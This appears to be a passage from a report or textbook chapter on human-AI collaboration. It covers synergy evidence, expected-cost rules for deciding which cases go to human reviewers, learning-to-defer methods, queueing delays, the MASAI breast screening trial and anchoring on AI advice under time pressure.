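Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the effect of relative skill with two tasks from Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*. Online workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, or identified birds from photographs:

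| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Bird images | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Cabrera and colleagues simulated the AI, so it was equally accurate in both tasks. For each participant, it got 19 of 20 ordinary items right but only 3 of 10 difficult ones. Cabrera and colleagues told participants it was 90% accurate. The scores in the last column appear to come from participants who also saw a warning on the difficult items that gave the AI's accuracy on items of that kind.

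In the bird task, the difficult items included two woodpecker species that the AI usually confused. Participants who saw its answers without a warning did worse on these than participants who had no AI. With the warning, participants went back to examining the birds themselves and did better.

The warning made no significant difference on the difficult hotel reviews, although participants could have used it without knowing anything about reviews. A review is either genuine or fake, so if the AI is right only 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. A participant who reversed the AI on the ten difficult reviews and followed it on the other twenty would have got 26 of 30 right, or 87%.

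Vaccaro and colleagues propose that a weaker judge is also worse at knowing when to defer to the AI. For example, someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one is unlikely to notice when the AI misjudges one, while someone who knows woodpeckers can see when the AI's answer doesn't match the picture. This is a hypothesis, since the experiments in the meta-analysis did not vary people's skill while holding everything else constant.

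### How often an override has to be right

The effect of adding a person is partly arithmetic. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) derives exact conditions for synergy in yes-or-no decisions, where the pair is more accurate than either the person or the AI alone. The conditions assume that when the person and the AI agree, their answer stands. If the AI is more accurate alone, there is synergy exactly when more than half of the person's overrides are right. If the person is more accurate alone, the AI must be right in more than half of the cases where the person gives way to it. In the example of 100 payments, the analyst overrode the model 14 times and was right 6 times, so the pair did worse than the model.

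The more accurate the AI is, the harder it is for a person to be right in half of their overrides. The table shows what happens in 100 yes-or-no decisions if the person is right 80% of the time and the two make their errors independently:

| AI's accuracy | Disagreements | Person is right in | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 35 | 20 | 57% |
| 85% | 29 | 12 | 41% |
| 95% | 23 | 4 | 17% |
| 99% | 21 | 1 | 4% |

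If the AI is right 75% of the time, the person can overrule it whenever they disagree and still be right in most of those cases. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the person has to pick out the 4 disagreements in 23 where the AI is wrong. Even doing this perfectly would add only four correct decisions in a hundred.

Campagner and colleagues also examined seven sets of medical data. In each, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. The last column, calculated from their counts, shows how often clinicians were right when they kept their own answer against the AI's:

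| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Risk of intestinal bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |

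Synergy appeared in the three tasks where clinicians were more accurate than the AI, and in none of the four where the AI was more accurate. These results from professionals match the pattern in the 2024 meta-analysis. The largest gain, for spinal X-rays, is based on only 288 decisions, and researchers simulated the AI in five of the seven tasks.

Campagner and colleagues call the four failures a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but by their own counts, clinicians lost most of the possible gain by relying on the AI too little. In those four tasks, clinicians whose first diagnosis was wrong kept it between 59% and 84% of the time when the AI was right. Those who were right at first kept their diagnosis against a wrong AI about 85% of the time or more. Committing to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer may have made clinicians reluctant to change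 it.

The requirement that half of all overrides be right also holds only if all errors are equally bad. If a missed fraud costs about twenty times as much as a false alarm, as in the Brazilian example, an analyst who stops payments that the model would release saves money even if only one in ten of those payments is fraudulent. Vaccaro and colleagues make the same point about rare but very serious errors in medicine and bail decisions.

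### What newer studies add

The same researchers later repeated their meta-analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They used AI agents to find and analyse the experiments, almost none of which were in the earlier meta-analysis. Across 420 papers, augmentation was +0.53 and synergy was −0.35, or −0.20 without the outlying experiments. The agents may have misread some papers, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each step. Still, the results are close enough to the earlier ones to suggest that switching to generative AI did not in itself produce synergy.

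Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes in the update came with a score for the AI alone. Most experiments with generative AI therefore show whether the AI helps a person, but not whether the pair does better than the AI alone. If a study finds that staff wrote better reports with a chatbot, an employer still can't tell from it whether the chatbot would have written equally good reports without them.

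How people and AI share the work seems to matter. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments gave the two different parts of the task in advance:

- Physical therapists corrected an AI's analysis of a patient's movements, and the AI then produced the assessment. This was 93% accurate, against 75% for therapists and 87% for the AI alone.
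- A model classified the images it was more confident about than it expected a person to be, and passed on the rest. Accuracy was 84%, against 67% for people and 75% for the AI.
- People edited summaries that an AI had drafted. The results scored 5.5 out of 7, below the 5.8 that people achieved by writing the summaries themselves.

Three experiments are too few to establish a general effect, and the last one shows that dividing the work can make the result worse. But the 2026 update also found more synergy where people and AI handled different parts of a task. The experiments differed in other ways too, so this finding is a reason to test dividing the work but doesn't yet prove that it helps.

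Many participants were also unrepresentative of experienced staff. In the 2024 meta-analysis, 164 of the 370 effect sizes came from crowdworkers, whom researchers recruit online for short tasks. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that participants typically had one session with about 30 cases and no practice. Only ten of the studies included a condition in which participants were told the right answers.

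Average synergy was +0.12 with this feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers, with averages of +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. No study compared the same task with and without feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. But it fits Kahneman and Klein's view that people need feedback to develop reliable intuition. A fraud analyst who learns within days which released payments were fraudulent may become much better at overriding the model than these participants were. A loan officer probably won't, because they get no such feedback on the loans they refuse.

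### What happens as AI improves

Experiments on people and AI go out of date quickly because the AI changes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updates the measurements of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR rates tasks by how long they take a person, and the length of task that leading models can complete has been doubling about every four months. At that rate it grows eightfold in a year, which is less time than many experiments take from first participant to publication. These are largely software tasks, so the figure doesn't show how fast models are improving at other work, such as assessing loans. But any finding that people beat AI at a task needs a date and the name of the model.

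As AI improves, it should outperform people on more tasks. Synergy was +0.46 on tasks where the person was better alone and −0.54 where the AI was, so the case for having a person redo the model's work should weaken over time. The 2024 meta-analysis contains some evidence against this, since average synergy rose from −0.56 for papers published in 2020 to +0.11 for those from 2023. But the experiments changed as well as the AI. Those using simple statistical models averaged −0.59 and those using deep learning −0.02, and Vaccaro and colleagues think researchers may also have got better at designing for synergy. The synergy of −0.35 in the 2026 update does not continue the rise.

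AI progress is also uneven. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, too. Developers can train models most easily on tasks where software can check the answer, so people may keep an advantage for longer where good work is hard to define.

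A person can still correct a very accurate model if they have information the model lacks. The table of disagreements is based on the assumption that the person is right 80% of the time on every kind of case. But a customer's phone call may make an analyst almost certain about a particular payment, however good the model is on average. As models improve, organisations will probably gain more from people who supply missing facts than from people who review the same data.

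### Reasons other than accuracy

An organisation may want a person involved in a decision even if that person makes it less accurate, because a model that was right 99% of the time would still not meet three other requirements by itself. *Accountability* requires someone who can explain the decision and answer for it. *Legitimacy* requires someone with recognised authority to make the decision, which matters a great deal when a public body removes a child from a family. The *right to be heard* requires that the people affected can put their case to someone who can change the outcome.

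In *Addressing the Synergy Gap*, Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026) argue that accuracy is only part of what makes a decision good. When people and AI reach a decision through a long exchange, it is hard to trace who contributed what, yet the organisation may have to justify the result to a regulator. They want organisations to keep decisions traceable and to avoid turning people into "rubber-stampers".

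Accountability justifies making a person responsible for the system and giving them the power to change or stop it, but it doesn't by itself require someone to approve every case. For example, a manager can be responsible for automatic stock orders by setting limits on them, monitoring errors and switching the software off if necessary.

Accountability doesn't justify requiring a signature from someone who can't influence the result. If a clerk has ten seconds per application and sees only the model's recommendation, the organisation has someone to blame, but nobody has examined the case. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), which discusses people and AI in research, similarly warns against keeping a person in the loop "ceremonially".

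Adding a person for these reasons can make decisions less accurate, and the people affected also have a claim to an accurate decision. Suppose a lender's model decides 900 of 1,000 applications correctly, but only 880 decisions are correct after loan officers recheck them all. Involving a person in every decision has then led to 20 more wrong ones. The lender could instead let the model decide and offer every refused applicant a conversation with an officer who can ask for new evidence and reverse the refusal. These applicants would get a real hearing, and accuracy might rise because they could provide information about their finances that the model didn't have.

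Appeals work only if the person harmed by a mistake knows about the decision and can object. Refused borrowers usually can, but a child usually can't when a child protection agency wrongly closes their referral. Someone therefore has to consider the child's side before the agency closes the case.

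## Deciding which cases go to a person

Loan officers who recheck every application can make a lender's decisions worse on average, even though some of those rechecks are clearly worthwhile. To find the applications where a recheck is likely to help, the lender can compare, for each one, the *expected loss* if software decides alone with the expected loss if a person reviews it first. An expected loss is the average loss over many cases of the same kind.

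### The expected-cost rule

Suppose a model estimates that a payment has probability *p* of being fraudulent. Let *M* be the cost of missing a fraud and *F* the cost of a false alarm, which is an honest payment that the bank blocks. If the bank releases every payment of this kind, a share *p* of them will be frauds, so it loses *pM* per payment on average. If it blocks them all, it loses (1 − *p*)*F*. Software can choose whichever is cheaper, so

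automatic loss = the smaller of *pM* and (1 − *p*)*F*.

The two are equal when *p* = *F* / (*M* + *F*). Without a reviewer, software should release payments below that probability and block those above it.

Reviewers make mistakes too. Let *m* be the share of frauds that the reviewer misses, *f* the share of honest payments that the reviewer wrongly blocks, and *c* the cost of the reviewer's time and of the delay. Then

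loss with review = *pmM* + (1 − *p*)*fF* + *c*.

A review is worthwhile when the automatic loss is larger than this. Setting the loss with review equal first to *pM* and then to (1 − *p*)*F* gives the two edges of the review band:

lower edge = (*fF* + *c*) / ((1 − *m*)*M* + *fF*)

upper edge = ((1 − *f*)*F* − *c*) / (*mM* + (1 − *f*)*F*)

If the lower edge comes out above the upper one, no payment of this kind is worth reviewing.

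### A payment example

The figures in this example are invented. A missed fraud costs €1,000 and a false alarm €50. A ten-minute review misses 10% of frauds, wrongly blocks 5% of honest payments and costs €10 in all. The expected loss with review is then

1,000 × 0.1*p* + 50 × 0.05(1 − *p*) + 10 = 12.5 + 97.5*p*.

At the lower edge, reviewing costs the same as releasing, so 1,000*p* = 12.5 + 97.5*p*, which gives *p* = 12.5 / 902.5 = 1.4%. At the upper edge, reviewing costs the same as blocking, so 50(1 − *p*) = 12.5 + 97.5*p*, which gives *p* = 37.5 / 147.5 = 25.4%. The bank should release payments with *p* below 1.4%, block those with *p* above 25.4% and send the rest to an analyst.

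Now suppose the analyst has only thirty seconds, so the review costs €0.50 but misses 40% of frauds and wrongly blocks 20% of honest payments. The loss with review becomes 10.5 + 390*p*, and the band shrinks to between 10.5 / 610 = 1.7% and 39.5 / 440 = 9.0%. The quicker review costs a twentieth as much but is worth doing for fewer payments, because the extra mistakes cost more than the bank saves on labour. Experiments on hurried reviewers have measured how much accuracy people actually lose.

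| Fraud probability | Release | Block | Ten-minute review | Thirty-second review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | €10.00 | €49.50 | €13.48 | €14.40 | Release |
| 2% | €20.00 | €49.00 | €14.45 | €18.30 | Ten-minute review |
| 5% | €50.00 | €47.50 | €17.38 | €30.00 | Ten-minute review |
| 15% | €150.00 | €42.50 | €27.13 | €69.00 | Ten-minute review |
| 40% | €400.00 | €30.00 | €51.50 | €166.50 | Block |

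The band lies far below 50% because a missed fraud is much worse than a false alarm. Reviews save the most near 4.8%, where software alone would switch from releasing to blocking. At 40%, the model is much less certain, but a review would still cost more than it saves, because blocking is cheap and the analyst might release a fraud.

The band also depends on the size of the payment. If both losses were a tenth as large, the automatic loss would never exceed €4.76, so a €10 review could not pay for itself. If both were ten times as large, the band would run from 0.4% to 31.5%. An organisation that uses the same score thresholds for all amounts, as the online merchant did, will probably review too many small payments and too few large ones.

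### Chow's reject option and Horvitz's two thresholds

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out when a pattern-recognition system should decline to classify something. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* attributes to Chow a cost-based rule under which a system should abstain when its expected loss from answering is greater than a fixed cost of abstaining.

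Treating review as a fixed cost works if the reviewer is never wrong. In the payment example, a perfect reviewer who cost €10 would be worth using when the probability of fraud is between 1% and 80%. The real reviewer's mistakes lower the upper limit to 25.4%, because the reviewer misses one in ten frauds and the expected cost of those misses rises with the probability of fraud.

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz applied the same reasoning to software that could ask a question before acting. LookOut, a Microsoft research prototype, estimated the probability that someone reading an email wanted to schedule a meeting. It did nothing if the probability was low, asked the user if it was in the middle, and opened the calendar and drafted an appointment if it was high. Asking is less annoying than an unwanted action but slower than a wanted one, so there are two probability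 thresholds, one for asking and one for acting. The thresholds depend on the situation. For example, an unwanted action is worse when the user is concentrating on something else, so the software should require a higher probability before it acts.

LookOut's users could also set the two thresholds directly, without specifying how bad each kind of error would be. Horvitz pointed out that such thresholds still imply a judgement about this, so managers can check whether their existing rules match what they believe. If a bank without reviewers blocks payments with a fraud probability above 10%, it is treating a missed fraud as nine times as bad as a false alarm, since *F* / (*M* + *F*) is 10% when *M* = 9*F*. If its managers believe a missed fraud is twenty times as bad, the threshold should be 4.8%.

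### When there are too few reviewers

The rule so far applies when reviewers have time for every case in the band. When they do not, the organisation should rank cases by the expected gain per minute of review, where the gain is the loss from an automatic decision minus the loss with review.

A ten-minute review gains about €30 for a payment with a 5% fraud probability, €15 at 15%, €6 at 2% and less than €1 at 25%. An analyst who works down the list from the highest probability would therefore start with payments that are barely worth reviewing. Review time also matters. An analyst who spends forty minutes on a complicated case to gain €60 could have gained €120 by reviewing four simple cases worth €30 each.

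A staff shortage can also be treated as a higher price for staff time. If each minute of review displaces other reviews that would have saved €1, the true cost of a ten-minute review is €20 instead of €10, and the band narrows to between 2.5% and 18.6%. It can widen again when the rush is over.

Staff shortages can reverse the choice between a thorough review and a quick one. For a single payment at 5%, the ten-minute review is better. But if 40 such payments are waiting and the analyst has an hour, six thorough reviews would save about €181 in total, while quick reviews of all 40 would save €700 and take twenty minutes. The analyst could spend the other forty minutes checking some of the payments again.

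### Queues

Enough staff on average can still mean long waits, because cases arrive unevenly. Consider one reviewer, payments that arrive at random, and reviews that take ten minutes on average but vary a good deal in length. If the *load*, the share of the time that the reviewer is busy, is *ρ*, the standard queueing formula gives

mean wait before the review starts = 10 minutes × *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*).

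| Load | Payments per hour | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.0 | 10 minutes |
| 80% | 4.8 | 40 minutes |
| 95% | 5.7 | 190 minutes |

Adding less than one payment per hour raises the wait from 40 minutes to more than three hours. The formula assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution, in which many reviews are short and a few are very long. If every review took exactly ten minutes, the waits would be half as long but would still rise by the same proportion.

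Even an 80% load is therefore too high for a single reviewer at a Brazilian bank that can hold a payment for only 30 minutes during the day, because the mean wait is 40 minutes. If two reviewers share a queue and twice as many payments arrive, the load is still 80% but the mean wait falls to about 18 minutes. A manager who tries to keep every reviewer busy all the time will make the waits longer, because a team needs some idle time to absorb bursts of cases.

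Each case sent for review also delays the cases behind it, and the decision to send it should account for that delay. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) derives a rule that does this for a language model that either answers a query itself or passes it to a queue of experts. The system should defer when the expected loss from a wrong answer is greater than the combined loss from the review and the extra congestion.

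For example, suppose a wrong answer costs €100 and answers with this level of confidence are right 90% of the time, so the expected cost of answering is €10. If a review costs €4 and nobody is waiting, the system should defer. If the queue is long and one more case would cause €8 of delay, deferring costs €12 and the system should answer. The review band therefore narrows as the queue grows, even if the model and the query stay the same.

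Saketos and colleagues tested their method on mathematics problems and medical exam questions. Taking the queue into account helped only when the experts could not keep up, but then it was essential. The researchers assumed that the experts were always right, so the results are better evidence about congestion than about the value of human review.

### Learning to defer

A review band based on fraud probability treats all payments with a 5% probability alike. But an analyst may be good at judging payments to private individuals and poor at judging those to foreign shops. *Learning to defer* is a family of methods that use past cases to learn where a person does better than the model. According to Saketos and colleagues, Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020) laid its foundations.

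The original form trains the model and the routing together to reduce the total loss. It needs past cases that record the data, the right answer and the person's decision. If the system keeps a case, the loss is the cost of any error the model makes. If it passes the case on, the loss is the cost of the review plus the cost of any error the person makes.

Training the model and the routing together can produce a different model. Suppose half of the doubtful payments go to individuals and half to shops, and analysts correctly judge 95% of payments to individuals but only 70% of payments to shops. A model trained by itself gets 80% right in each group. If the bank then sends the payments to individuals to analysts, the system gets 87.5% right. Joint training can instead fit the model mainly to payments to shops, because analysts will decide the rest. If this raises the model's accuracy on shops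 to 88%, the system gets 91.5% right. These figures are invented too, and a large model that can learn both groups well would gain less from joint training.

Training the system is difficult because each case either goes to the person or doesn't, so a tiny adjustment usually changes no decision and doesn't show which adjustments would help. Researchers therefore minimise a *surrogate loss*, a smoother substitute for the quantity they want to reduce. Much of the theory, including *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), is about which surrogates lead to the right routing.

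Many organisations rent their model and cannot retrain it. They can use two-stage deferral, which *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) describes as keeping the predictors fixed and learning only whom to send each case to. The organisation gives up the gain from a specialised model but can change the routing without changing the model.

Most teams have more than one reviewer, so the system must also choose among them. This raises several practical problems:

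- *Training data.* The usual methods need every expert's answer to every training case. With five analysts and 10,000 cases, that makes 50,000 reviews. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) reduces the number by asking only some of the experts about each case.
- *Workload.* A system that always picks the best expert may send most cases to a few people. Alves and colleagues (2024), whose work Saketos and colleagues describe, set a limit for each expert and assign cases within those limits. That method relies on estimates of the experts' error rates made beforehand, whereas *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) deals with learning who is good at what while the work is going on.
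- *Change.* Clinicians work in shifts and may become less accurate when tired. Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, allow for experts who come and go and whose accuracy drifts, and their method needs feedback only on the expert who handled the case.

For a small team, a simple band with a few exceptions for analysts' known specialities may work nearly as well as learning to defer, which requires many cases with reliable outcomes. The analyst who is best at rare frauds may have seen only a dozen of them.

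### Paying for a better model

All of these methods are ways to select which cases a given model should pass to a person. An organisation can also buy or train a better model, so that fewer cases need a person. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, model how much accuracy a firm should pay for. Extra accuracy becomes steadily more expensive, so a firm may do best to stop at a fairly good model and pay people to handle the remaining cases.

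To work out how much labour a given model saves, they measure uncertainty by *entropy*, which is higher when there are more possible answers and none stands out. The share of working time saved is

*r* = (*H*₀ − *H*₁) / (*H*₀ − *H*₂),

where *H*₀ is the uncertainty at the start, *H*₁ what remains after the model has done its part, and *H*₂ what is acceptable at the end. A model that removes three quarters of the uncertainty that someone has to remove saves three quarters of the time. In their estimates, a small training effort saves 80% of the work when an image belongs to one of two categories, but only 35% when there are 500. A larger effort raises these figures to 91% and 75%.

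Li and colleagues applied the model to 420 visual tasks in US jobs, such as inspecting baggage. They estimated the cost of accuracy from experiments with an image-recognition model and took the accuracy that each task requires from a survey of 3,778 people familiar with the jobs. The table shows what share of the pay for this visual work would be worth automating:

| Who shares the cost of the system | Partly automated | Fully automated | Not worth automating |
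|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm builds its own | 8.4% | 2.4% | 89.2% |
| The whole economy shares one system per task | 3.8% | 95.8% | 0.4% |

Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run, not just a stage on the way to full automation, but their figures support this only when each firm pays for its own system. When firms share the cost, full automation is cheapest in almost every case. They treat sharing across the whole economy as an upper limit, but sharing within narrow industry groups already makes 96.7% of the work worth automating at least in part. Many firms now rent general models from a few suppliers, so the cost of better models seems a weak reason to keep people on routine visual work.

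The model is of little help with decisions that have serious consequences. It sets the required accuracy at the level people typically reach, counts saved wages as the only benefit and does not distinguish trivial errors from disastrous ones. It also covers only computer vision. An organisation would still need the expected-cost rule to decide whether a person should check the riskiest cases.

### A trial in breast cancer screening

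The Swedish MASAI trial used AI scores to decide how many radiologists read each breast cancer screening examination. In European screening, two radiologists normally read every set of X-ray images. MASAI randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this double reading or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Only 7.2% of examinations in the AI group had a score of 10 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

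*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the trial's final results. *Sensitivity*, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% with standard reading. *Specificity*, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. The main measure was the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its aim of showing that AI support was not much worse than standard reading.

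In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report interim results for the first 80,000 women. The AI group needed 46,345 readings, 44% fewer than the 83,231 in the group with standard double reading. The researchers did not measure the time saved, but at an assumed 50 readings an hour it would be 4.6 months of one radiologist's work.

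The interim results also show how unevenly the cancers were spread. The last column is calculated from the same assumed reading speed:

| AI score | Share of examinations | Examinations per cancer found | Reading time per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 76% | About 5,000 | About 100 hours |
| 8–9 | 16% | 212 | About 4 hours |
| 10 (two readers) | 7% | 14 | About half an hour |

In the trial, a person read every examination, including those with the lowest scores in the table. Leaving those unread would remove three quarters of the cases from the radiologists' lists, but it would risk missing the six cancers they found in this group of some 30,000 women. Whether finding one cancer justifies 100 hours of a radiologist's time depends on the value of early detection and on what else the radiologist could do in that time.

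The table also doesn't show what the second reader contributed. The expected-cost rule compares the results with and without an extra review, and a group with many cancers may gain little from a second reading if the first reader finds nearly all of them. To measure the gain, a trial would have to randomly assign examinations with the same score to one reader or two.

MASAI also did not test the allocation of readers by itself. For scores of 8 to 10, the software marked suspicious areas on the images, and radiologists could turn on these marks after a first look. The higher sensitivity may come mainly from the marks. However, Li and colleagues cite research by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky which found that showing people the AI's predictions adds little once uncertain cases go to people and confident ones go to AI. One reason is that people make less effort when the AI seems confident.

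Radiologists still had many decisions to make. The software put 1.2% of examinations in an extra-high-risk group. Radiologists had instructions to call back every woman in this group for further tests, except for obvious false alarms, but Hernström and colleagues report that they called back only 38.9%. If the hospital had called back the whole group automatically, it would have alarmed hundreds of women unnecessarily.

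### Where the rule breaks down

The calculation depends on *calibration*, how closely the model's probabilities match how often things happen. If a model is well calibrated, about 5% of the payments it gives a 5% probability of fraud are fraudulent. Many scores are not probabilities. The merchant's scores from 0 to 1000 rank purchases by risk, but a score of 560 does not mean a 56% chance of fraud. If a model gives a group of payments a 1% probability of fraud when the true figure is 3%, the bank releases them and loses €30 per payment on average, although a ten-minute review would have cut the loss to about €15. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of case.

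An organisation can check calibration by grouping past cases by score and counting the outcomes, but only if it knows the outcomes. A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and a bank may never find out that a payment it blocked was legitimate. In the system that Saketos and colleagues studied, the right answer becomes known only if an expert reviews the case. If the model happened to be right on a few early cases, it could look more reliable than it is. The system would then stop sending similar cases to experts, and no further reviews would reveal the mistake. Their method therefore assumes that the model is unreliable at each level of confidence until enough reviews show otherwise.

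A simpler precaution is to review a random sample of cases outside the band. In the payment example, reviewing a payment at 40% instead of blocking it costs an extra €21.50, so reviewing twenty such payments a day would cost an extra €430. The bank can use these reviews to check whether the automatic blocks are right, and reduce the sample once it has evidence that they are.

*Unfamiliar cases* are harder to deal with, because a model can be well calibrated on past payments and still give a new kind of scam only a 0.2% probability of fraud. The payment then falls below the band, and nobody looks at it. The organisation needs a separate test of whether a case resembles those the model was trained on, and should send those that don't to a person whatever their score. It also needs a fallback for cases the model cannot score. In MASAI, the software failed to score 0.7% of the examinations in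 the AI group, and these went to standard double reading.

The rule also works only if somebody can estimate the costs, though a rough range is often enough. If a missed fraud costs between €500 and €2,000, the band for ten-minute reviews runs from 2.8% to 38.5% at €500 and from 0.7% to 15.2% at €2,000. Payments between 2.8% and 15.2% should go to an analyst either way, so managers need to debate only the parts of the two bands that don't overlap.

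No such range exists for a child left in danger or a family wrongly separated. If an agency picked numbers for these harms, the result would mostly reflect its choice. An expected-cost calculation also adds up losses without regard to who suffers them, so enough small savings for a public body could outweigh grave harm to one child. For these decisions, people with the authority to do so should first decide which cases always need a person. The calculation can then help determine which of those cases should come first or get a second reader.

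The last weakness is that *reviewers may make the same errors as the model*. A reviewer who misses 10% of all frauds may miss a much larger share of those in the band, because these look most like honest payments. If the reviewer sees the same data as the model, the same frauds may fool both. In the payment example, if the reviewer missed 60% of the frauds in the band instead of 10%, the band would shrink from 1.4%–25.4% to 3.1%–5.8%, and most reviews in the original band would lose money.

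How much the errors overlap varies by task. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* applied an AI system to past screening images. At the same specificity, the AI found 68.3% of the cancers and the first radiologist found 68.6%. Yet the AI gave its highest risk score to 40% of the interval cancers, which the radiologists had not found at screening. Some of these may have been impossible to see at the time, and a high score doesn't show that the AI system located the cancer. Still, two readers with about the same accuracy can miss different cancers. Before relying on a review band, an organisation should therefore measure its reviewers' error rates on cases from inside the band, because these will usually be higher than their average over all cases.

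## What short deadlines change

Reviewers' error rates depend partly on how long they have for each case. In the invented payment example, cutting the review from ten minutes to thirty seconds narrowed the range of payments worth reviewing, because the analyst made more errors. In experiments, time pressure also changes how people use an AI's advice, though not always in the same direction.

### Anchoring on the AI's answer

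People who see an answer before they have worked out their own tend to start from it and adjust too little. Psychologists call this *anchoring*. Adjusting takes effort, so people who are short of time will probably stop adjusting sooner and end up closer to the AI's answer.

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi et al., 2020) tested this with 47 online workers, who predicted whether students would pass or fail a class. The workers first practised on 15 students, and the researchers told them that the AI was 85% accurate. They then had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds to judge each of 36 more students, with the AI's prediction on the screen. For eight of these students, the researchers had reversed a correct AI prediction.

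Participants rejected the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. For the other 28 students, they disagreed with the AI about 10% of the time under both limits, so the extra time helped them find errors rather than making them disagree more in general. The size of the effect is uncertain, because each person saw only two reversed predictions at each time limit.

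Rastogi and colleagues describe anchoring as a fault in how people weigh evidence. In simplified form,

odds behind the decision = (odds from the case data)^*α* × (odds from the AI's answer)^*β*.

Someone who weighs everything correctly has *α* = *β* = 1. Suppose the data on a payment give odds of 3 to 1 that it is legitimate, while the AI's fraud alert, given its record, should count 2 to 1 for fraud. The combined odds are then 3 to 2 that the payment is legitimate, and the analyst should release it. If the analyst gives the alert double weight (*β* = 2), it counts 4 to 1, and the odds become 4 to 3 for fraud.

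An analyst without time to read all the data can make the same mistake without overrating the AI. If *α* falls to 0.5, the data count for only √3 ≈ 1.7 to 1, and the alert outweighs them. A warning about the AI's error rate can correct an inflated *β*, but it doesn't help an analyst who hasn't read all the data.

If extra time helps people catch errors, it makes sense to spend it where the AI is most likely to be wrong. In a second experiment with 479 people, Rastogi and colleagues gave some participants 25 seconds when the AI was unsure and 10 seconds when it was confident. Their overall accuracy was 61.0%, no better than the 61.5% of participants who had about 18 seconds for every student. The table shows only the cases where the AI was both unsure and wrong:

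| What participants had | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| 25 seconds, no AI | 61.8% |
| 18 seconds, AI's answer | 36.4% |
| 25 seconds, AI's answer | 37.5% |
| 25 seconds, AI's answer and a note that the AI was unsure | 43.8% |

Participants who saw the AI's wrong answer did far worse than those who had the same amount of time but never saw it, so more time only partly corrects anchoring. The note that the AI was unsure recovered about a quarter of the lost performance.

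### How much accuracy people lose

Time pressure also makes people worse at deciding on their own, so relying more on the AI under a deadline can be sensible. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) measured both effects with logic puzzles. Participants played doctors treating sick aliens and used a set of rules to find the medicine that matched the most symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine in 60% of cases, an adequate one in 20% and a wrong one in 20%.

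Some participants saw the recommendation together with the puzzle (*AI-first order*). Others gave their own answer, then saw the recommendation and could change it (*human-first order*). In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with no timer or with a 60-second countdown for each puzzle, which they could overrun. They scored 1 point for the best medicine and 0.5 points for an adequate one. Overreliance is the share of the AI's wrong or merely adequate recommendations that they followed.

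| | Average score, no clock → clock | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | – |
| AI-first | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Human-first | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

The AI alone would have scored 0.70. The deadline lowered scores by 0.15 points per puzzle for people without AI, but by only 0.03 for people with it. The deadline therefore made the AI more useful, but it also made people more likely to copy the AI's mistakes.

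In the AI-first order, participants with a clock solved about 88 puzzles an hour, compared with 47 for those without one. They earned far more points per hour, but they also lost about 23 points an hour through mistakes, compared with 11. That trade-off may suit an office that sorts enquiries, but not a hospital ward where one mistake can kill.

An earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, with 159 people, found no significant rise in overreliance when people worked with a clock. Each participant alternated between five-minute shifts with and without the clock. Participants kept hurrying after the clock disappeared, which made the two conditions harder to compare.

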